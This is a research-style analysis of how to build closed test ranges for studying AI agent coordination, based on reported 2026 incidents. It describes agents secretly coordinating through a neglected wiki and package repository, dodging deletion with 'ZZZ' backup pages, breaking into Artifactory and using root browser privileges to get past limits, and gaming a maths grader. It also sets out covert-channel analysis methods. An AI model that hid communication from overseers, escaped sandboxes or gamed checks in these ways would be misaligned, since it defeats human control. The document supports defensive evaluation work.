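An agent can also reach a page without searching for it. A forum's listing shows recent threads, and a link on one site can lead to another. Most wikis have a recent-changes page with the latest edits at the top. A new page stands out there if the wiki is rarely edited, like DSE wiki, which people edited about twice a year, but on a busy wiki other edits may push it off the first screen within minutes. An agent can also guess an address, or guess what kind of site would be useful and look for one.

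Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its agents first chose DSE wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki during training, so that new agents could go to it from the start. He also explains that this kind of wiki suited the agents because OpenAI's controls mostly allowed only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and DSE wiki's old software, UseMod, also accepts edits through them.

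The people who found the wiki showed that a model can find such a site by guessing. According to Willison, they asked the model Kimi K3 what kinds of software might accept edits through GET requests, and its answer included early wikis. When they asked for examples, UseModWiki was second on its list of wikis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that they also asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. Two agents running on the same model could make the same guess without contacting each other.

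A closed range could help separate these explanations. The builder could install the same wiki software twice, once under DSE wiki's old address and once under an invented one, with links to both. Agents that go straight to the old address probably remember it from training, while those that look for any UseMod wiki are more likely to be reasoning from the type of software.

The number of possible meeting places also matters. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. One volunteer gave his own agent the known posts and told it to search for the odd names and phrases in them. Most of the finds were only a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

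Suppose two agents each choose a site independently, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of choosing each site. The chance that they meet is:

chance of meeting = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

If two agents independently choose among 14 equally attractive sites, the chance that they pick the same one is 7%. If one site attracts 60% of the choices and the other 13 share the rest equally, the chance is 37%. In a range with a single wiki, any two agents that look for a wiki will meet there.

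To measure discovery, the builder of a range should give agents only what they would normally have, such as a start page, a mailbox and a search engine. If the prompt gives the address of every service, the agents don't have to find anything. The proxy can record each agent's first visit to the forum and the page that led there.

A builder can check part of this before running any agents. A script can start from the page that agents see first, follow the links and count the clicks needed to reach a new thread on the original and on the copy. It can also record how long a new post stays on the first screen of the listing. To check the models' guesses, researchers could ask each model many times where it would look for help and see which of the sites it names exist in the range.

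### Moderation

Services moderate posts before and after they appear. A filter compares new posts with patterns such as banned words or suspicious links, and rejects matches or holds them for review. A rate limit caps how many posts one account or network address can make in a given time. Account checks may require an email confirmation, a CAPTCHA or a certain amount of past activity. Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* explains that Wikipedia editors gain privileges as they spend more time editing, and that only experienced editors can lock articles or look up other users' network addresses.

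People handle what automatic checks miss, usually by working through a queue of reports or recent posts, and users can appeal. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that wrote Wikipedia articles and openly said it was an AI. One editor silenced it with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude models, and another blocked its account. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked on its talk page what it had been for, and the agent answered the next day. Blocked Wikipedia accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, so a copy that disables blocked accounts completely would remove a place where agents could still leave messages.

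Account checks can determine whether an agent acts at all. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They measured how often the models attacked outsiders in 100 simulated hacking exercises by slipping malicious code into software other people use. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two other models did not complete the attack, their reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 could not get an email account or pass the CAPTCHA to create a GitHub account. The other five models mostly gave up because the attack was harmful or outside the task. Removing a sign-up check would probably change the behaviour of Mythos 5 and the two models like it more than that of the other five.

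A new installation of forum software lacks the original's lists of known spammers. Some forums also send new posts to an outside spam-checking service, which a closed range cannot reach. If all the agents reach the copy through one proxy, they may all appear to share one network address, so a limit or ban meant for one visitor would affect them all.

A builder can test automatic moderation by submitting the same 200 posts to the original software and the copy, then comparing what share each version blocks and how long it takes. The posts should include ordinary messages, obvious spam and borderline cases. To study human moderation, a researcher can use the deletion logs that many wikis publish to work out how long pages usually last and in what order moderators remove them.

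### The DSE wiki's deletion queue

On DSE wiki, a human moderator could not keep up with spam from AI agents. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the administrator noticed the spam on 2 June and spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. Gulf News' *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki* reports that at the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day for five days while the administrator deleted about 100. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times.

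The dates of the five days are uncertain. Business Today places them after 19 June, but the edits stopped on 22 June. Mowshowitz dates the contest to 16–22 June, which fits better.

With 400 new pages and 100 deletions each day, the backlog grows by 300 a day. After five days it is 1,500 pages. Once posting stops, clearing it at 100 a day takes another 15 days.

The real clean-up took about five weeks. At 100 pages a day, the administrator would have deleted 3,500 pages in that time. Either the administrator had many more pages to delete than the five busiest days produced, or slowed to about 43 a day, or both. The calculation also leaves out changes to existing pages, which must have made up a large part of the roughly 13,000 edits in the busiest week.

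On 19 June, the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and began making backups with names starting with "ZZZ". Willison quotes a notice in which an agent warned that a "cleanup/deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and gave the name of a backup page.

The same example shows how much this could help them. Suppose the administrator deletes the oldest pages first. A page created at the end of the first day is number 400 in the queue, so it is deleted at the end of the fourth day, after three days online. If the administrator deletes pages alphabetically at the same rate, a page whose name starts with "ZZZ" is among the last of the 2,000 deleted, on about day 20, after around 19 days online. The advantage shrinks if every agent uses the prefix.

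To copy this administrator, a range needs a program that deletes pages at a set rate, in a set order and at set times. The rate has to match the length of the run, because an evening clean-up would never happen during a two-hour test. If agents create 40 pages an hour in that test, deleting ten an hour keeps the ratio of four to one.

### No moderator, or an instant one

Suppose again that one of the ten agents with faulty data files posts the solution at 10:02 and another opens the thread at 10:07. The table shows what the second agent finds under three kinds of moderation, along with the result of the five-day example.

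| Moderator | What the second agent finds at 10:07 | Pages left after five days | What agents could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The solution | 2,000 | Posts are permanent |
| Instant, removes every agent post | Nothing | 0 | Posting here is useless |
| Every evening, 100 pages in alphabetical order | The solution | 1,500 | Which pages will last longest |

Only the evening moderator gives agents a reason to make backups. In a range without a moderator, a researcher might conclude that agents don't protect their messages, when nothing had threatened those messages. With an instant moderator, coordination on the forum would fail, and the agents might stop or move to another channel. The evening moderator barely affects agents that need an answer within minutes, but it makes building a lasting collection harder.

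*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with no effective moderation. In a single run, 100 agents worked on 71 maths problems, with a public board, direct messages and a library that automatically received every successful solution. They solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader, and the method spread through the library. Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted false solutions to the other 34 problems.

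About a quarter of the agents objected to the cheating, and some reported it. But nobody read the reports as they arrived, and the agents had no tool for removing a false solution from the library. A moderator who checked once a day would have made no difference to this run. A removal tool might have, though the agents could also have used it against each other.

Many volunteers moderate the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis, which include Wikipedia. The foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports edits that the foundation believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for practice. Other agents left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the investigation found no sign that agents used any of the foundation's services to coordinate.

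Active moderation may have helped, but the comparison with DSE wiki is not controlled. The sites use different software, and many of the agents could send only the kind of request that UseMod accepts for edits. The agents may also have preferred a site where few people would notice them. A range could test the effect of moderation by running two copies of a wiki with the same software and seeded content, only one of which has active moderators.

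### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently in a copy just because it recognises the platform as a copy. In hacking exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

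These figures do not apply directly to a closed range. In the exercises, the suspicion was correct because a language model made up the replies to the agents' commands. A range with real software returns real results, but it can have other flaws. In one run, Mythos 5 decided that GitHub was real because it had a genuine encryption certificate, which the model reasoned no test range could have. Most closed ranges use private certificates, which would fail this check.

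Suspicion can also affect the search for channels. In another excerpt, Mythos 5 reasoned that an emulated package registry might let it publish a package with little or no authentication. An agent that thinks this way may try to write to places it would leave alone on the real internet, which would make improvised message boards look more common than they are. An agent that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may instead behave more cautiously than usual, which could make such boards look too rare.

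*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making a simulation more realistic changes what models do. One model simulated the environment of the model under test. Before each action, the simulating model wrote several versions of it, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the most realistic. The researchers measured realism by showing the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and counting how often it rated the test as more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about 50% of the time.

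The method raised this figure from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 less often took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. However, the more realistic tests were also subtler and strayed further from their planned scenarios, so recognition alone may not explain the changes. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which sabotage fell to almost nothing, but that study both made the surroundings more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave, so it doesn't isolate the effect of realism either.

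Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always determine how it behaves. Järviniemi and colleagues re-created an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer while calling the maintainer a simulated persona. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the July attack, found that agents often recognised the task as artificial. One model, GLM 5.2, tried methods outside its instructions after concluding that its abilities were being tested. The researchers still do not consider this recognition the main cause of the behaviour they observed, and they point out that OpenAI's own agents knew they were taking ExploitGym.

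None of these studies measured coordination through a shared service, so it is unclear how much recognition would affect such coordination. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that the task itself can reveal a test, however realistic the surroundings. For example, ten data files with the same fault might look suspicious even on a perfect copy of a forum.

### A paired test

The most direct test of fidelity is to run the same task on the original and on the copy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* did something similar with single agents. It took tasks from UK AISI's real use of Claude Code, a programming agent, reran them in a test environment and asked a model which transcript in each pair was more likely to come from a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with 50 real tasks. Even with their best single method, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the re-creation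 as more realistic less than 20% of the time.

A study of coordination should compare what the agents do on the copy and on the original, as well as how the transcripts look. The original should be either the researchers' own installation of the real software or a private workspace on a commercial service, with moderators and members who have agreed to take part. The agents' traffic should reach only that service.

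Both versions need the same model, instructions, posts and number of agents. The researchers should alternate runs of the two versions so that a change in the model provider's service does not affect only one. The runs should produce at least the following measures.

| Feature | Measures to compare |
|---|---|
| Search | Delay before a new post is searchable; rank of the solution for the agents' own queries; share of agents that open it |
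| Public discovery | Share of agents that reach the forum without its address; time taken; page they came from |
| Moderation | Share of posts removed; time until removal; whether agents repost, rename, move elsewhere or stop |
| Coordination | Share of agents that read another agent's post; share that fix their files |
| Recognition | Share of transcripts in which an agent calls the service simulated |

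A private original can show whether the copy's software and moderation lead to the same behaviour, but it lacks a public forum's incoming links and visitors. The researchers also need click counts and listing times from the public site to compare discovery.

A small test could miss a large difference between the copy and the original, so finding no significant difference does not show that the copy is faithful. Suppose the solution reaches another agent in 30 of 50 runs on the original and 25 of 50 on the copy. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 29 points. With 200 runs on each platform and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. They should also compare two batches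 of runs on the original to see how much results vary when nothing has changed.

If the copy fails, the measures can help locate the fault. When agents on both versions reach the forum equally often but open the solution less often on the copy, the copy's search is a likely cause. The researchers can give the copy the original's search results for the same queries and run the test again. If the gap closes, search was the fault. Otherwise, they can match the timing of deletions to the original's and repeat the test.

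When a copy passes a test, the result applies only to the model and task tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged its tool results as fabricated far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a copy that works for one model may fail for the next.

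## Inventories: finding which channel classes a range lacks

Fidelity tests only cover services that a range already contains. A builder relying on them in April 2026 would not have learned to add a package repository or a neglected wiki, where OpenAI's agents set up message boards over the following weeks. To find such gaps, a builder needs an inventory of channel classes. The builder can make one by listing communication products, using a catalogue from security defenders, or working out what one agent can change and another can observe.

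### Listing products by name

The quickest inventory is a list of the products people use to communicate, such as chat, forums, email and shared documents. The builder chooses a program for each and ticks it off once it is installed.

Such a list would have missed both boards. It has no entry for a package repository, and a builder could tick off shared documents by adding a wiki that requires a login, which DSE wiki does not.

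A product list is useful for checking that an emulated office has the tools its staff would use. It is poor for finding missing channel classes because it includes only what its author thought of.

### Borrowing a catalogue from defenders

The US nonprofit MITRE runs ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer networks. The most relevant entry, *Web Service* (2017), covers attackers who use a legitimate outside website to relay data to or from a compromised computer. The October 2025 version gives 45 examples. Most involve file storage, paste sites (where people post text and share its link), code hosts, chat services or social media. Paste sites appear in eight examples and code hosts in seven, but none mentions a wiki or a package registry.

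The entry would not have led a builder to either board. Its definition excludes Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted internally. DSE wiki fits the definition, but a builder who turned the examples into a list of classes would have left wikis out. The catalogue covers slightly more of the sites investigators found later. According to Reuters, most investigators identified a core set of wikis, online text storage sites and link shorteners run by two universities. The examples include text storage but not wikis or link shorteners.

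Attackers and OpenAI's agents also had different reasons for choosing a site. MITRE explains that popular services give attackers cover, because computers in the target network probably use them already. Satter and Seetharaman report that many of the sites OpenAI's agents allegedly used were obscure. An agent that can only request pages needs a site that accepts text through a page request, however few people visit it.

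MITRE divides the technique by whether the attacker uses the service to send commands one way, communicate in both directions, or post a pointer to another server. A separate entry, *Exfiltration Over Web Service*, covers sending stolen data out. These divisions help defenders recognise an attack, but the same file-storage site can fall under all of them, and none specifies who may write, who may read or how long the content lasts. A range builder can take the kinds of service from the catalogue but has to work out the access rules separately.

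### Lampson's confinement problem

The alternative is to start from the system and ask how anything in it could carry information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from passing that data to the program's owner. The program could save a file where the owner will look, send a message, or hide information in the bill for its services. It could also open and close files in a pattern the owner can detect, or vary how heavily it loads the computer.

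Lampson sorts these leaks into three groups: storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the computer. Covert channels are those that nobody meant to carry information. Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considers this impractical because programs depend on other services. OpenAI faced the same difficulty when its agents needed software packages.

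Lampson concludes that the system's designers would have to list every possible channel and block each one. He doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. A range builder has the same difficulty identifying channels, but needs to keep some open to study coordination.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) turned the search for channels into a procedure. The analyst first lists every resource that more than one process, or running program, can read or change. The analyst then splits each resource into attributes, because one process may, for example, see only a file's size and another only whether it is locked. The attributes become the rows of a table, and the operations processes can perform become the columns. The analyst writes R (reference) in a cell if the operation's result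 depends on the attribute, and M (modify) if the operation changes it.

Only a row with both an R and an M can be a channel. For a storage channel, where the sender changes something and the receiver detects the change, Kemmerer gives four conditions:

- The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can make the attribute change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
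- Some mechanism lets them start communicating and keep events in the right order.

Kemmerer's example system has ten attributes and eight file operations. Five rows contain both letters, but only two attributes are potential covert channels: whether a file is locked and which processes have it open. If one process has a file open, another process cannot lock it, so the second process learns something about the first when its attempt fails. Kemmerer discards the other three rows because the processes could already communicate legally, a process would only be signalling to itself, or the receiver would learn nothing useful. A coordination study should keep the legal channels, since agents may use those too.

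The following matrix applies the method to a simple package repository. It is an illustration and does not describe OpenAI's installation.

| Attribute | Fetch a package | Store a file | List folders | View an item's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R | M | | |
| Folder names | | M | R | |
| Descriptive fields | | M | | R |
| Download count | M | | | R |

All four rows contain an R and an M, so this one service could provide four channels. OpenAI's agents used the first three: file contents in May, then folder names and, to a lesser extent, descriptive fields in July. A builder who had filled in the matrix using the agents' shared credentials would have found all three. Kemmerer's fourth condition was harder for the agents to meet because they had to notice each other and agree on how to mark a message.

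### Indirect channels

An operation can also reveal information it does not read directly. Suppose an agent posts a link in a private chat room, and the chat server fetches the linked page to show a preview. The website counts the visit on a public statistics page. A second agent that cannot enter the room can still see from the statistics that the linked page was requested.

Kemmerer finds such chains by extending the matrix. Wherever an operation references an attribute, the analyst looks for other operations that modify that attribute, and adds everything those operations reference to the first operation's column. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear.

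*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents requested one news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page showed these requests, which contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data and another person's access key. A builder who treated fetching a page only as a way to read would have missed this channel.

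### What the matrix misses

If a range has no wiki, its matrix has no row for one. A builder using this method would have found DSE wiki only by applying it to the websites agents could reach in the original environment, and by noticing that fetching a page from this wiki could modify it. The web has too many sites to check this way, so the methods work best together. The builder can use catalogues and incident reports to identify kinds of service, then use the matrix to examine a typical example of each.

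Kemmerer warns that a matrix based on a written description will miss some channels that appear only in the code. A range builder can instead test the installed software by carrying out each operation from one agent's account and checking what changes for another agent.

The matrix is weak on timing channels, in which the sender affects how long something takes. Kemmerer gives separate conditions for them, but the University of Texas lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* state that the matrix works only for storage channels. Kemmerer also assumes a single processor running one process at a time, whereas a range has many machines. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, gives the broadest definition: "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". By that definition, the list for a range would be endless. Neither of the 2026 boards depended on timing, so a builder can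 reasonably start with storage channels.

Kemmerer suggests measuring each channel's capacity before deciding whether it matters. In one real system, the channels he found typically carried 20 bits per second, and the fastest carried 5,000. A channel too slow for conversation may still be fast enough for a short answer. At 20 bits per second, a 200-character message would take 80 seconds, assuming eight bits per character, but the number 34, which one agent in the digit-sum task needed from its partner, fits in six bits and would arrive in under a third of a second.

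### A worked gap analysis

The ten agents with faulty data files have four services: a members-only chat with stored history, a moderated forum, a mailing list with a public archive, and a document store that requires an account. To look for gaps, the builder can put five questions to these services and to classes outside the range:

- **Write:** Can an agent add text without its own account on the service?
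- **Read:** Can an agent read the text without its own account?
- **Search:** Can a stranger find the text by searching for words in it?
- **Lasts:** Will the text still be there after a week if nobody removes it?
- **Moderated:** Do people or filters remove most unwanted text within a day?

The answers below illustrate typical settings, and individual services differ. Wikipedia, for example, has far more moderation than the neglected wikis in the table. Disposable mail means temporary inboxes that need no registration. On some services, anyone who knows the address can open the inbox.

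| Class | Write | Read | Search | Lasts | Moderated | Same answers in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (in the range) | No | No | No | Yes | No | – |
| Document store (in the range) | No | No | No | Yes | No | – |
| Forum (in the range) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mailing list (in the range) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Neglected public wiki | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
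| Package repository with a shared login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Paste site | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| Comment section | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Disposable mail | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Code host or issue tracker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mailing list |
| Public package registry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mailing list |

Five of the seven outside classes have no equivalent in the range, and all five let an agent write without its own account. Every service in the range requires an agent to have its own account, so in this example that one access rule explains all the gaps.

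The questions have the same answers for the neglected wiki and the shared package repository, although one is a public website and the other is internal infrastructure. Both boards of 2026 therefore belong to the same missing combination of answers. A builder who had looked for missing combinations might have found it without thinking of package repositories. This is partly hindsight, though, because someone choosing the questions before May 2026 might have chosen different ones.

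The mailing list differs from this combination in only one answer. If the builder lets people post to the list without subscribing, the range gains the combination without new software. The list would still be an imperfect substitute, because agents could not edit each other's messages and would not come across it while installing a package.

Matching answers do not guarantee a good substitute either. A code host matches the mailing list on all five questions, but an agent that writes code is much more likely to visit the code host. Chat and the document store also match, although chat pushes messages to its members and readers have to open a document themselves. Extra questions, such as whether others can edit the text or whether the agents' task leads them to the service, would separate these cases. But each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations, so five questions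 give 32 and eight give 256.

Disposable mail matters mostly because it gives agents access to other services. collusion.wiki lists disposable addresses among the resources the wiki agents seem to have obtained. An agent with a spare address can receive a confirmation message and open another account, which makes a forum's registration rule much weaker. Agents can't do this in a range where each has one mailbox and cannot create more.

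### Estimating what two lists both missed

The table has no row for link shorteners, although investigators found that agents had used two. Any inventory will have omissions like this, and comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain.

Suppose one person lists 12 channel classes, another lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14. The first person found 8 of the second person's 10 classes, or 80%. If that person also found 80% of all the classes that exist, then 12 is 80% of the total:

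estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The estimate suggests that one class is still missing. All these figures are illustrations.

Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers have applied it to inspections since the early 1990s. Two reviewers separately look for faults in the same design or code, and the team uses the overlap between their lists to help estimate how many faults remain and decide whether to do another inspection.

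With lists this short, a small disagreement about definitions changes the estimate a lot. One person's "paste sites" might include services for sharing code snippets, while the other's might not. If they count these as different classes, only 7 classes are shared, and the estimate rises to about 17, against 15 found. If only 6 are shared, the estimate is 20, against 16 found. The estimated number of missing classes has then risen from one to four, so the two people should agree on what counts as a class before comparing their lists.

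The calculation also assumes that a class on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Similar lists break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose 25 classes exist, but 10 are so obscure that neither person would think of them. The lists could contain 12 and 10 classes with 8 shared, and the formula would give a total of 15 even though 11 classes were missing from both lists.

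The searches for OpenAI's agents had this problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a Reuters article that counts six sets of independent investigators. They worked for different groups, but their lists were not statistically independent. Satter and Seetharaman explain in the article that the investigators relied on similar clues, such as matching usernames, the timing of posts, and questions on the same obscure subjects. At least one searcher began with the first team's data, according to Axios, and that team later added ten newly found sites to its own report. If agents had used other names on an unrelated task, all the searchers could have missed them, even if their lists agreed closely.

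Two people are more likely to produce independent lists if they use different methods. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied the shared resource matrix and another technique to the same secure computer design, then compared their strengths and weaknesses. For a range, one person could work from incident reports while another fills in a matrix from the installed software, with neither seeing the other's list. Two language models would be a poor choice because they have learned from much of the same text.

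Lists can also be too different. If one person considers only public websites and the other only internal infrastructure, their lists will share few classes and the estimate will be far too high. Both people therefore need to cover the same scope, even if they search it differently.

### Which gaps to fill first

The order should depend on which services the agents would use for their work. The ten agents with data files are likely to install software, so a package repository comes first. Agents have also used one as a message board before, and the range needs some source of packages anyway.

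An open wiki is a reasonable second choice because DSE wiki had far more recorded activity than the other public sites. Agents made about 17,000 edits there, while Nolan reports close to 30 edits on a high-school chemistry wiki and just over 100 messages on text-sharing sites. These figures cover only what investigators found, and the two wikis show that use can vary widely within one class.

A paste site is easy to add, since a small program can store a text and return it at its own address. Disposable mail is worth adding if the study includes sign-up. Comment sections can wait, because the core set of sites that Reuters describes has none.

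The order would be different for other tasks. For agents that review code, a code host and issue tracker should come first, even though all five answers are the same for the mailing list.

The range's name server can also log every website that agents look for and fail to reach, and the builder can sort these failed requests by class. If 30 of 50 agents look for a code host and only two look for a paste site, the code host is the more urgent gap. This method underestimates demand for sites that agents would normally reach through links or search results, because nothing in the range points to them. Agents that know they are offline may not try to reach any sites.

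The builder should add one class at a time and compare the results with runs that lack it. If no agent uses a new comment section in 50 runs, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. That may be low enough to leave comment sections out of a small study.

### More services, more ways out

Every service added to a range widens its attack surface, the set of places where an intruder can look for a weakness. For example, agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's package repository to reach the internet.

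The risk grows with the number of services. Suppose each service has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that would let agents out. The chance of at least one such flaw is 7.8% with four services and 18.3% with ten. If a separate barrier around the range stops 95% of escapes, the figures fall to about 0.4% and 0.9%. In this example, adding the barrier reduces the risk much more than removing six services would. The calculation fails if the same flaw defeats both the service and the barrier, so the barrier should not depend on the software it is meant to contain.

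Leaving a service out is also risky, because agents that can't reach a service they need may attack the systems they can reach. OpenAI found that its models were particularly likely to probe their environment when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to compromise Artifactory to get internet access.

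A copied service with a missing feature can have a similar effect. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine), and used them to change the post. The browser's set-up was the weakness, but the missing function gave the agent a reason to look for it. Before running agents, a builder should check that each task can be completed with the services provided.

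Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls another program that its user does not fully trust, the second program must also be confined. In a range, the forum, the wiki and the package repository therefore need the same isolation as the agents. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after the July attack. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can reach, and it now places network controls around the wider cluster as well as each sandbox.

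Old software is the hardest case. A faithful copy of DSE wiki would need a program that accepts edits in an outdated way and may have other weaknesses. The builder could instead write a small wiki that accepts the same edits and does little else. It would have less code to attack and would be enough to test whether agents use a place where anyone can write. A study of how agents improvise still needs the original program, preferably on a virtual machine used for nothing else.
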